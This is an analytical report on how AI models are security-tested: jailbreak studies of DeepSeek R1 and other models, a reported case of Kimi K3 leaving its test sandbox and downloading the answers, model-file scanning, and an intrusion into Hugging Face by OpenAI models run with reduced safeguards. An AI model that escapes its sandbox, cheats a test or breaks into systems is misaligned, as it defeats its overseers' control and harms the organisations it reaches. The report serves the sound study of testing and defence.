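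The comparison with other models is less clear than the headline suggested. The attacks worked on OpenAI's model for 13 of the 50 prompts, or 26%, and the gap between that and R1's result is too large to be chance. But SecurityWeek reported rates of 36% to 96% for the other models, and 96% is 48 prompts, only two fewer than for R1. If R1 and another model were equally vulnerable and their results differed on only two prompts, R1 would do worse on both one time in four. Commenters on Cisco's post noticed that Llama and GPT-4o, both American, had done little better than R1.

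Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. To test that, Cisco would have needed a version of the same model trained differently. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards.

Cisco reported the benchmark, the sample size and the measure of success, so readers could check the arithmetic. It did not list the 50 prompts, print R1's answers or say which size of R1 it had tested. Two readers commented to ask for the missing details.

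### A bigger test that is harder to check

The November report has a much larger sample but discloses less of what another team would need to repeat the tests. Its single prompts came from a private database, so outsiders cannot rerun them. Secrecy keeps the prompts out of training data, but readers have to trust that Cisco chose them well.

Across the eight models, single-prompt attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, compared with 64% for attacks made over longer conversations. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, its gpt-oss-20b model had refused 96% to 98% of the time. Cisco's single prompts succeeded against the model 6% of the time, which Chang and colleagues considered roughly consistent with OpenAI's results, but Cisco's longer conversations succeeded 40% of the time. A customer who had read only OpenAI's figures would have expected a much safer chatbot than the one Cisco found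 in longer conversations.

The exact rates are less reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both wrote the attacker's messages and judged whether the attack had worked. Researchers who checked the scoring in jailbreak papers found that automated judges can be badly wrong. Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and negatives but do not estimate how many there were.

Even the number of conversations is uncertain. The report describes 499 "across all models", or about 62 each. But the design combines 96 harmful goals with five strategies, which makes 480 conversations, so Cisco probably meant 499 per model. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest rate in conversations, 26%, followed by gpt-oss-20b at 40%. That gap could be chance if each model had 62 conversations, but almost certainly isn't if each had 499.

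Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma was by far the smallest of the eight models, with 1 billion parameters, and may sometimes have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. Comparing it with a larger Gemma would help separate the two explanations, and the report lists comparisons within model families as future work.

Cisco's headline number is also too high. The company said that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) repeated the claim two days later. Based on the rates in the report, the ratio ranges from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The basic finding still holds, since conversations worked better than single prompts on all eight models.

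The report's disclaimer says that the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a follow-up on closed models, reached a similar commercial conclusion. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it argued that companies need protection outside the model because no model withstood persistent attacks. Cisco sells such protection, though the advice is sensible for many companies.

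### How the government's R1 test differed

CAISI's evaluation supports Cisco's main finding about DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique, the May 2025 update of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST called this update DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 users could learn from the evaluation that upgrading would not solve the problem. In November, V3.1 failed on 18% of single prompts in Cisco's test, but this result cannot show whether DeepSeek improved, because Cisco had tested R1 with different questions and a different method.

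CAISI also measured performance, cost, censorship and how easily attackers could hijack an agent built on each model. Its evaluation took far longer than Cisco's test, and the results came out eight months after Cisco's.

A public sponsor does not make a test neutral. CAISI ran the evaluation in response to a presidential plan to have it study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used it to announce that American AI "dominates". The choice of American models also helped the American side. CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, all newer than the models that had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test.

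### The Kimi K3 escape

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, had got out of a test environment. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Frontier was testing the model's defensive skills and had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet. Kimi K3 downloaded the answers instead of solving the task, but did not attack anyone. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, had also worked on Cisco's R1 test.

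Singer said the model lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute that followed, in which the UK AI Security Institute replied that users of its testing software are responsible for configuring it.

Neither The Next Web nor The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported how many times Frontier ran the test, how it scored the runs or what other models did in the same environment. One episode shows that Kimi K3 can cheat this way, but not how often it does or whether rival models would cheat less. Frontier warned that any capable model with similar access would look for such leaks, which weakens the case that Kimi K3 is unusual.

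Later reports also made the incident sound more serious. Frontier had built the environment with the British institute's free software, but The Straits Times described the environment as the institute's own. The OECD's incident monitor then logged the event as *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), while noting that no harm had occurred.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had published their own assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after its release and two weeks before these reports. Like Singer, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They also measured its skill on 41 tasks involving browser flaws. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained full control of the target, which the most capable models did in about 20 tasks. "Very good" is therefore a fair description by the standards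 of open-weight models at the time, but not by those of the best closed models. The institutes also published confidence intervals and explained how their simulated network differed from a real one, so readers could judge how far to trust the results.

### What companies do well

Security companies can start quickly because they already have the staff, computers and test software. MindFort, a security startup, ranked Kimi K3 fifth of twelve models on its own hacking benchmark before Moonshot had released the weights. It counted a finding only after a second AI model had reproduced it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compared K3 with GLM-5.2, which Irregular had tested earlier, and found K3 much more reliable over long sessions. A university team without a large cluster would have struggled to run either test.

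These two reports are partly favorable to Kimi K3, so commercial testers do not always gain by making a model look bad. A company that automates security work may profit from finding a cheap model that does it well.

Some companies also pay for routine tests. Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard dates from March 23, 2026, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley promised to add models to it as developers release them. F5, another security company, updates F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* monthly. RiskRubric.ai, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described at its launch, grades more than 40 models and also updates its results monthly. It tests each model with over 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 hostile ones.

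Leaderboards like these are the closest commercial equivalent to continuous monitoring. They can bring customers back each month, whereas a single report is only briefly in the news. But their sponsors decide what counts as safe. Cisco's score depends only on how well a model resists attacks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also checks whether models answer harmless requests. A company that sells filters has less reason to emphasize that measure, because its own product may block harmless requests.

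### Do the tests follow the headlines?

Cisco said it tested R1 because the model had dominated the news for a week and few people had discussed its security. Protect AI's *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models* later tested R1 with the company's own scanning product and rated it high risk. Frontier, MindFort and Irregular tested Kimi K3, as did the two governments.

Popularity is a good reason to test a model, but headlines are an imperfect guide to popularity. NIST found that, one month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. That means gpt-oss had more than twice as many early downloads as R1. Yet Cisco published its R1 test eleven days after the model's release and took three months to publish results for gpt-oss-20b, in its November comparison. It published a separate evaluation of the gpt-oss series in 2026.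 One company's timing is weak evidence of a general pattern, and Cisco may have tested R1 sooner because R1 was a new kind of open model.

Nonprofits choose prominent Chinese models too. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, found in its *Security Stress Test* that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November 2026, its researchers Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack. Filter sales cannot explain these choices, since FAR.AI is a nonprofit that raises money from donors, but testing famous models attracts donors' attention as well.

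Comparisons and leaderboards extend testing to more models. Cisco's November report included Mistral Large 2, which was about 15 months old, and F5 tests both the most popular models and those its customers use. But all eight models in Cisco's comparison were versions released by their original developers. A report on a fine-tune with a few hundred users would attract little press coverage and few customers, however poor the model's safeguards were.

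## Why does scanning model files attract commercial money when testing behavior does not?

Security companies rarely test how an obscure fine-tune behaves, but several scan its files soon after someone uploads it. Malicious code in a model file can harm the company that downloads it, so companies pay to keep such files out. A model without safeguards mostly harms other people, so the company that downloads it has little reason to pay for a test of its behavior. Companies buy behavioral tests of their own AI products because failures would cost them money, but they usually keep the results private.

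### How opening a file can run a program

To share a model, a developer has to save it as a file. Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model, which a computer follows when it opens the file. Pickle, a Python format that used to dominate model sharing, works this way. As Hugging Face warns, a pickle file can run any code its author chooses on the computer that opens it. That code could steal passwords before the user types a prompt, and the model might then work normally.

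Other formats can carry code too. JFrog (2025), which sells software security tools, explains that files for the machine learning system TensorFlow may run code when they load or when the model produces an answer. With GGUF files, the danger comes when the model produces an answer.

Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to remove this risk. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file contains a header that describes the weights, followed by the weights as raw numbers. Neither part contains instructions, so the software that loads the file has nothing to run. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed it to the PyTorch Foundation so that no single company would control it.

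Scanning is still useful because many models come in formats other than Safetensors, and a repository can contain scripts and configuration files besides the weights. Safetensors has no effect on what a model writes.

A simple scanner reads a file's instructions without following them and looks for functions that attackers often use, while a more thorough one extracts the embedded code and works out what it would do. Neither has to run the model. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the company scans every file each time an uploader changes a repository, which can take a few minutes. If a scanner marks a file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it. It usually leaves the model on the site, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

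### Most flagged files are not malicious

By April 1, 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, about one repository in 27 had a reported issue.

Very few of the models Protect AI flags are likely to be attacks. It flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. In an earlier count of more than 400,000 models, it found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

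JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of those labels to be false alarms. Many came from a function that attackers sometimes use but ordinary machine learning libraries use too. More than 28,000 models had the milder label "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog argued that so many warnings lead users to ignore them.

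JFrog sells a competing scanner, which it says eliminates 96% of the false alarms, so it had an interest in reporting a high figure. It also counts a warning about a file that runs harmless code as a false alarm, whereas Protect AI counts that warning as correct. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, and vice versa. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

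The published counts of malicious models are much lower. When JFrog announced its partnership with Hugging Face, it had identified 25 previously undetected malicious models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Root0ne's survey of the hub in November 2026 found five malicious repositories. Both counts are partial, because JFrog's leaves out models that others had already caught and Root0ne could find only what was still online.

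### Free warnings and paid blocking

Protect AI began scanning the hub for Hugging Face in October 2024, and JFrog followed in March 2025. Cisco later agreed to scan every public file with an updated version of ClamAV, its free antivirus program. Hugging Face had already used ClamAV for a few years. In October 2025, Socket, which checks software packages for malicious code, started experimental scans of models. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) called this Socket's first step into the market. The same month, VirusTotal (2025), a malware analysis service, announced that Hugging Face would display its results beside each file. According to a summary of *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (Carreira and Quintero), that partnership covers more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

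A warning on the hub is a public good, like a published audit. Security companies can give it away because they sell software that acts on it automatically. Protect AI extended its free scanner, ModelScan, into a product called Guardian, which lets a company enforce rules about the models its staff may use, according to Help Net Security's *Protect AI Guardian scans ML models*. JFrog sells a service that blocks downloads of models it considers high-risk. Cisco lets customers block models that may contain threats, have risky licenses or come from "politically sensitive regions". A bank with hundreds of programmers cannot count on all of them to read the free warnings, so it may pay for software that stops the download.

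Scanning the hub also helps these companies improve their products. VirusTotal expects the partnership to expand its research on threats to AI models. Protect AI, which rewards outside researchers for reporting weaknesses, received more than 200 reports about model files in the first six months of its partnership and used them to update its scanner.

Official advice also supports demand for scanning. American, Canadian and British security agencies have told organizations to scan pre-trained models for malicious code, as *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models* reports. Security managers can cite that advice when they request a budget for it.

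In July 2025 Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI. Palo Alto Networks (2025) did not give the price in its announcement, but said that Protect AI's technology would be central to Prisma AIRS, its set of AI security products. According to the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Prisma AIRS has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, and has more than 800 customers. That averages about $125,000 per customer, but a typical customer probably pays less, because one payments company committed a high seven-figure sum.

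The $100 million covers all of Prisma AIRS, which also includes behavioral testing, filters for models in use and security for AI agents, so scanning may account for only a small part of it. The difference between scanning and behavioral testing is clearer on the hub, where companies scan millions of strangers' models but test the behavior of very few.

### How the two services differ

| | Scanning a model's files | Testing a model's behavior |
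|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a fault | Mainly the company that opens the file | Often strangers, such as victims of a scam; sometimes the company that uses the model |
| Who pays | Security companies and Hugging Face, for warnings on the hub; business customers, for blocking | Governments, donors and security companies, for public tests; businesses, for private tests of their own products |
| Whether people agree on what a fault is | Mostly, though scanners disagree about code that may be harmless | No, because people want models to refuse different things |
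| Cost per model | Very low; Cisco says that its scanner detects risky code in milliseconds | From about $4 in processor time for 1,000 questions to a small model to more than $10,000 for repeated fine-tuning of a very large one |
| Automation | Almost complete | Easy for asking questions, unreliable for judging the answers |
| What to do about a finding | Do not open the file, or get the model in a safer format | Depends on who will use the model and for what |

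The lack of an agreed definition affects releases as well as tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A security company that sold a pass or fail grade for behavior would have to choose its own standard and persuade customers to accept it.

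Behavioral test results are also harder to act on. If a scanner finds code that steals passwords, no sensible company will open the file. If a behavioral test finds that a model complies with 30% of harmful requests, a company that uses it to sort invoices could reasonably keep using it, while one that runs a chatbot for teenagers should not.

A large company with a reason to pay could afford a quick test of every new model. Cisco reported that Hugging Face was adding a model every seven seconds on average, or about 12,300 a day. Asking each one 1,000 questions would cost about $18 million a year in processor time if they were all language models with 8 billion parameters. That is roughly an eighth of Hugging Face's estimated revenue and a trivial sum for Nvidia. The actual cost would be higher because someone would have to check the grading and some models are far larger, although many others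 are smaller or do not produce text.

Even a free and perfectly accurate test would give the company with the invoices little reason to change models. Its staff do not ask for help with weapons, and it loses nothing when a criminal elsewhere does. The difference in spending therefore seems to depend more on who suffers the harm than on the cost of testing. There are exceptions, since malicious code can use one company's computers to attack another, and a model with weak safeguards can embarrass the company that offers it to customers.

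### The break-in at Hugging Face

A hub can itself be breached. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected AI agents inside part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens.

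After the breach, Hugging Face fixed the weakness and improved its alarms so that a serious warning would reach staff within minutes. It had to do this whoever was to blame, and a worse breach could have driven users away. If a criminal used a model from the site, stripped of its safeguards, to attack a hospital, the hospital would suffer most of the damage. Hugging Face might get bad publicity, but it would not have to rebuild its own systems.

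Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the models had been running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems after evaluations that OpenAI had chosen to run.

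ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defenses, and for details of the attack that others could study. TechSpot reported soon afterward that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

The investigation also showed why people disagree about what counts as good behavior in a model. Hugging Face first tried to use closed models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Many safety tests would count the closed models' refusals as successes, even though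 they prevented Hugging Face from using those models to investigate the attack.

Later that month Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, according to Semafor. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes contributions to an "open defense stack", including identity checks, isolation, safe file formats, scanning, and a research framework meant to make AI agents' behavior easier to test and audit. Companies that run agents have a direct interest in all of these, because an agent that misbehaves can damage their own systems.

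### Why companies keep their own test results private

Prisma AIRS tests behavior through red teaming, in which testers or software attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. In Palo Alto Networks' announcement, an executive at the government contractor Leidos welcomed the option of using one supplier for file scanning, automated red teaming and protection of models in use. Cisco's AI Defense also tests customers' models.

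These sales show that a market for behavioral testing exists, and they fit the explanation that companies pay to avoid harm to themselves. Suppose an airline builds a chatbot on an open-weight model. If the chatbot promises refunds that do not exist or reveals another passenger's booking, the airline loses money and customers, so it will pay to find such faults before launch. It has much less reason to pay to learn whether a criminal could use the same model to write scam letters.

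The airline also has reasons to keep the results private. A published list of weaknesses would help attackers until the airline fixed them. Journalists could quote the list, and an injured customer's lawyer could use it to argue that the airline had known about them. Rival airlines using the same model would benefit from a test they had not paid for. The testing company may prefer secrecy too, because a private collection of successful attacks makes its product better than its competitors'.

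Publishing every test result might not help outsiders much. The airline tests the model together with its own instructions, filters and customer data, so some faults would be specific to its chatbot. But a testing company with hundreds of customers will probably see the same open-weight model fail in the same way in several products. It could publish those shared faults without naming customers, after giving them time to fix the faults. Customers would have to agree to this, perhaps in return for a lower price.

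### Could liability, insurance or procurement create public results?

Liability law could make companies pay for harm that currently falls on others. Its effect on testing would depend on whom the law held responsible. If the airline were liable for its chatbot's advice, it would buy more private tests. If a developer were liable for what strangers do with its weights, it would have a reason to test the model for misuse before release. The Record noted that the break-in is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Developers already prohibit some uses in their licenses, but Özcan and colleagues point out that these terms are hard to enforce. They cite allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the license.

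Strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, would suit open-weight models poorly because enough fine-tuning can defeat any known safeguard. It could deter companies from releasing weights and still lead to few useful tests. A rule that punished only carelessness would reward testing, but courts would need a standard for how much testing is enough, and developers have not agreed on one. Either rule could also discourage developers from publishing test results, since a bad result would be evidence against them. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by giving some legal protection to developers that publish their tests and act on the results.

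Insurance could solve part of the free-rider problem. Suppose the $50,000 audit in the earlier example would save each of the 1,000 companies $500 in losses. An insurer that covers those losses for 300 of the companies would save $150,000, so it could profitably buy the audit alone. It would break even with 100 customers.

The insurer would want its own customers to see the results, but it would gain nothing by sharing them with companies insured elsewhere. It would also pay only for tests related to losses it covers. The airline's policy would not normally cover a stranger who lost money to a scammer using another copy of the model. The insurer would therefore have no reason to test for that harm unless liability rules made a policyholder responsible for it.

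Procurement rules can get public results more directly, because a buyer can require publication in the contract. A government could refuse to buy any product built on an open-weight model unless the supplier published an audit of the exact version inside it, including any fine-tuning. The supplier would pay for the audit and could include the cost in its price. The government could also require tests for harm to outsiders, which the supplier might otherwise ignore. Hedlin's proposal to pay developers for models that meet set standards works similarly.

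To be fair to small suppliers, a government could accept one published audit of a model version for every product that used that version unaltered. Each supplier might then wait for another to pay for the audit, unless the government split the cost among them. The contract would also have to require new tests after an update, or a supplier could keep showing an audit of a version it no longer used. A rule for suppliers would not cover an agency whose own staff download a free model, so the agency would have to commission and publish that audit itself.

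## What did funding for open-source software security achieve after Heartbleed?

In 2014 Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL, exposed servers across the internet and showed how little anyone was paying for the library's upkeep. Technology companies, and later the German government, began to fund the upkeep of open-source software. This funding has paid for security engineers and audits, and has made popular software harder to tamper with. It did not prevent two later emergencies, Log4Shell and the XZ Utils backdoor. What these funders spend on AI goes mostly to the software around models rather than to testing how models behave.

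### Heartbleed and OpenSSL's finances

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between computers, such as a password on its way to a bank. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that a connection is still working by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also states how long the message is, and OpenSSL did not check that figure. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the other computer's memory. Each request could reveal up to 64 kilobytes, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), which might include passwords or the server's secret key. The flaw, named Heartbleed, had been there for about two years when researchers disclosed it on April 7, 2014.

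In a post reproduced in *economics of free software* (2014), Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote that the project's foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also sold support contracts and consulting, but its gross income had never passed $1 million in a year. OpenSSL had one full-time employee and needed half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Marquess told LinuxInsider that most of the other developers were volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere. He also said the project had never had a security audit, according to an article republished by Portside.

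ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 a year would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours of work on the more than half a million lines of code in OpenSSL. That leaves out contract income, but customers mostly paid for support or specific features, and none paid for someone to reread the old code.

Users sent roughly 200 donations in the days after the disclosure. The total, about $9,000, was less than a month's salary for an engineer earning $120,000 a year.

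### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

Larger sums came from companies that depended on OpenSSL. On April 24, 2014, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. DBTA's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Prioritizes Critical Open Source Projects* lists 17 companies behind it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. By 2015 they had committed roughly $5.5 million over three years, according to eWeek (2015). That averages about $108,000 per company per year, so a company unwilling to pay for OpenSSL's upkeep alone could share the cost for less than one engineer's salary.

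The first grants went to OpenSSL, to the remote-login program OpenSSH, and to the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computers' clocks. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reports that OpenSSL got two full-time developers and money for an audit. With its existing employee, OpenSSL then had three people, half the number Marquess had asked for. The initiative also paid for test computers, travel and meetings, according to the Linux Foundation's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Adds New Members*. A committee of member companies chose the projects with help from outside experts, including Bruce Schneier.

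The initiative overcame the free-rider problem for a few important projects, but only after Heartbleed had shown companies what they could lose. ACM Queue wrote that security "is a game you can win only by losing first" and that funding OpenSSL had not solved the wider problem.

### The funds that followed

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation started in 2020, continued the work on a larger scale. It had 117 member organizations in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Much of its activity is teaching, standards and shared tools. Its technical council gave $663,248 to 14 OpenSSF projects in 2025, up from $100,000 for five the year before.

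Bigger grants come from Alpha-Omega, an associated project that Google and Microsoft launched in February 2022 with $5 million. In 2025 it paid out more than $7 million. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* says that over $3.5 million went to security engineers at major open-source foundations, $1.75 million to package registries (the sites from which programmers download code), and $1.25 million to more than 60 audits. Half the money paid for continuing work by these engineers. Less than a fifth paid for audits, which cost no more than about $21,000 each on average.

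The registry grants can protect many projects at once. One improvement, trusted publishing, lets developers release a new version without keeping a long-lived password in their build systems, where an attacker might steal it. Alpha-Omega gave the Rust Foundation $216,000 to add trusted publishing to the registry for the Rust programming language and to build a tool that shows what each package can do.

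Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, began in October 2022. Parliament first set aside €3.5 million a year, according to Interoperable Europe, but the fund had €11.5 million for 2023 and €17 million for 2024 (Sovereign Tech Fund, *Frequently Asked Questions*). When the government decided to turn the fund into an agency, the fund had received 500 applications. They requested a total of €114 million, nearly five times the €23.5 million it had been able to offer (both sums are from heise's *More than funding*).

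The Sovereign Tech Fund's awards are larger than most audits would need. It has supported more than 60 projects with over €24.6 million, or roughly €400,000 each on average (Nestor (2026), in *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*). That total is probably out of date, because it barely exceeds heise's earlier figure. In November 2026 the Sovereign Tech Agency committed more than €1 million to Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. In December it agreed to pay €464,160 for improvements to the FreeBSD operating system (Dickison (2026), in *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*).

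A European version may follow. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) asks for at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. So far there is a pilot, which a group of EU member states announced in March 2026.

### What the money bought

The clearest published results are counts of work done and faults found. These counts overlap, because Alpha-Omega is one of OpenSSF's projects and pays for some of the audits that the nonprofit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) organizes.

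| Program | Result reported for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OSTIF | 24 published audits, with 231 findings that affected security |
| OpenSSF's group on critical projects | 52 issues addressed, 6 new or updated threat models, 5 testing systems added or improved |
| OpenSSF's group on registries | 8 security features added across 6 registries |
| OpenSSF's database of malicious packages | About 78,000 reports from four registries |

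OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* implies almost ten security findings per audit, so auditors were still finding many problems in important open-source software in 2025. But a count of findings can rise because auditors worked harder or picked worse software. The summary of OpenSSF's report refers to 52 "vulnerabilities fixed", while the detailed section calls them "issues, findings, or hardening recommendations", which may include advice about faults that nobody could have exploited.

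Better evidence would come from following funded and similar unfunded projects for several years and comparing the serious flaws that attackers found first. Without such a comparison, the registry features are the most convincing result. A thief cannot steal a password that a developer no longer stores, so the benefit is clear without counting vulnerabilities.

### AI companies join, and bug reports pile up

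In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. AI had made it much easier to find flaws in open-source code, and volunteers were receiving more reports than they could check. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement (2026) that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers also needed help sorting and processing the reports.

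Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers have the same abilities. If all $12.5 million went to that goal, it would come to $1,250 per project. That might pay for software and some guidance, but not for someone to spend weeks fixing the flaws the software finds.

Anthropic has since offered far more in credits than in cash. Notebookcheck reported that it promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to a model good at finding flaws. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Like the Tinker credits that Thinking Machines Lab gives researchers, these cannot pay a salary. But they are more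 useful for software security, because the same models can patch flaws as well as find them. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, competitors' AI systems found 18 real flaws in open-source software and produced working patches for 11 of them.

### Log4Shell and the choice of projects

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. A feature added in 2013 let Log4j get extra information from other computers while writing an entry. If an attacker got a program to record specially written text, perhaps by typing it as a username, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

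The Core Infrastructure Initiative had started with software that does obviously sensitive work, such as encryption and remote login. Log4j keeps logs, which sounds harmless. Volunteers maintained it, but it did not look neglected because it belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a large and respected organization. Many companies did not know they were running it because it came inside products they had bought. A list of the software that depended on Log4j would have been a better guide to its importance than its function.

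Funders now use such lists. OpenSSF calculates a Criticality Score every month for 500,000 projects, and Alpha-Omega combines these scores with expert opinion and a Harvard census of widely used software. The score is an imperfect measure of need. Its original formula rewarded many contributors and frequent changes as well as many dependents, so a vital library with one volunteer and few changes could rank below a more active one.

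Log4Shell also shows how hard it is to get dull work done. Volkan Yazıcı, a maintainer, wrote at the time that they all disliked the vulnerable feature but had kept it so that older programs would keep working. Removing it would have meant warning users and helping them adapt, and a volunteer who did that well would have received mostly complaints.

The newer funds, Alpha-Omega and the German fund, cannot fairly be blamed for Log4Shell, because both started after it. The flaw added urgency to the German plans. The 2014 initiative had about $1.8 million a year, enough for a handful of projects.

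### XZ Utils and the tired maintainer

By 2024 OpenSSF, Alpha-Omega and the German fund were all operating, yet XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with nearly every Linux system, still depended on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements. Other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was slow and pressed for a second maintainer. Collin eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing hidden code that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on some Linux servers.

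In March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing something else when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and raised the alarm before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the release. He could trace the cause because the code was open, which is a point in favor of the "many eyes" argument, but nobody had been assigned to look for problems.

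Collin needed dependable help, such as a paid second maintainer whose identity someone had checked. An audit would have been the wrong thing to fund. Before 2024 it would have found no backdoor, and a favorable report might have given people more confidence in a project that an attacker was about to take over.

Even a fund for maintainers could have made things worse. In 2023 Jia Tan looked like a productive contributor to an important project that was short of people, so a program that gave stipends to the most active contributors might have paid the attacker. Alpha-Omega lowers this risk when it pays for engineers whom a foundation employs, because the foundation knows who they are. But XZ Utils, like many small projects, had no foundation behind it.

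### What carries over to models

Paying for maintenance makes sense in AI too, though usually for the tests rather than the models. OpenAI and Alibaba already employ people to build their next models, but nobody has the same reason to maintain a public benchmark after its paper is published. Someone has to adapt it to new model formats, replace questions that have leaked into training data and correct the scoring when researchers find it unreliable. Widely used tests such as HarmBench are a little like OpenSSL in 2014, with many users who each have little reason to pay for this work.

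Ranking by dependence is harder for models than for software. A program normally lists the packages it needs because it will not work without them, but a fine-tuned model works just as well if nobody names its parent. But a rough ranking would be enough to start with, since a small number of parent models account for so many of the derivatives.

The number of people who depend on a model measures only part of the danger it poses. Attackers used Log4Shell against the people running Log4j, so the possible harm grew with the number of installations. But a single capable criminal can do great damage with a model stripped of its safeguards, even if hardly anyone else has downloaded it. A fund could use a list of the most popular models to find those that might fail their own users, but it would need a second list, based on what models can do, to find those that criminals might misuse.

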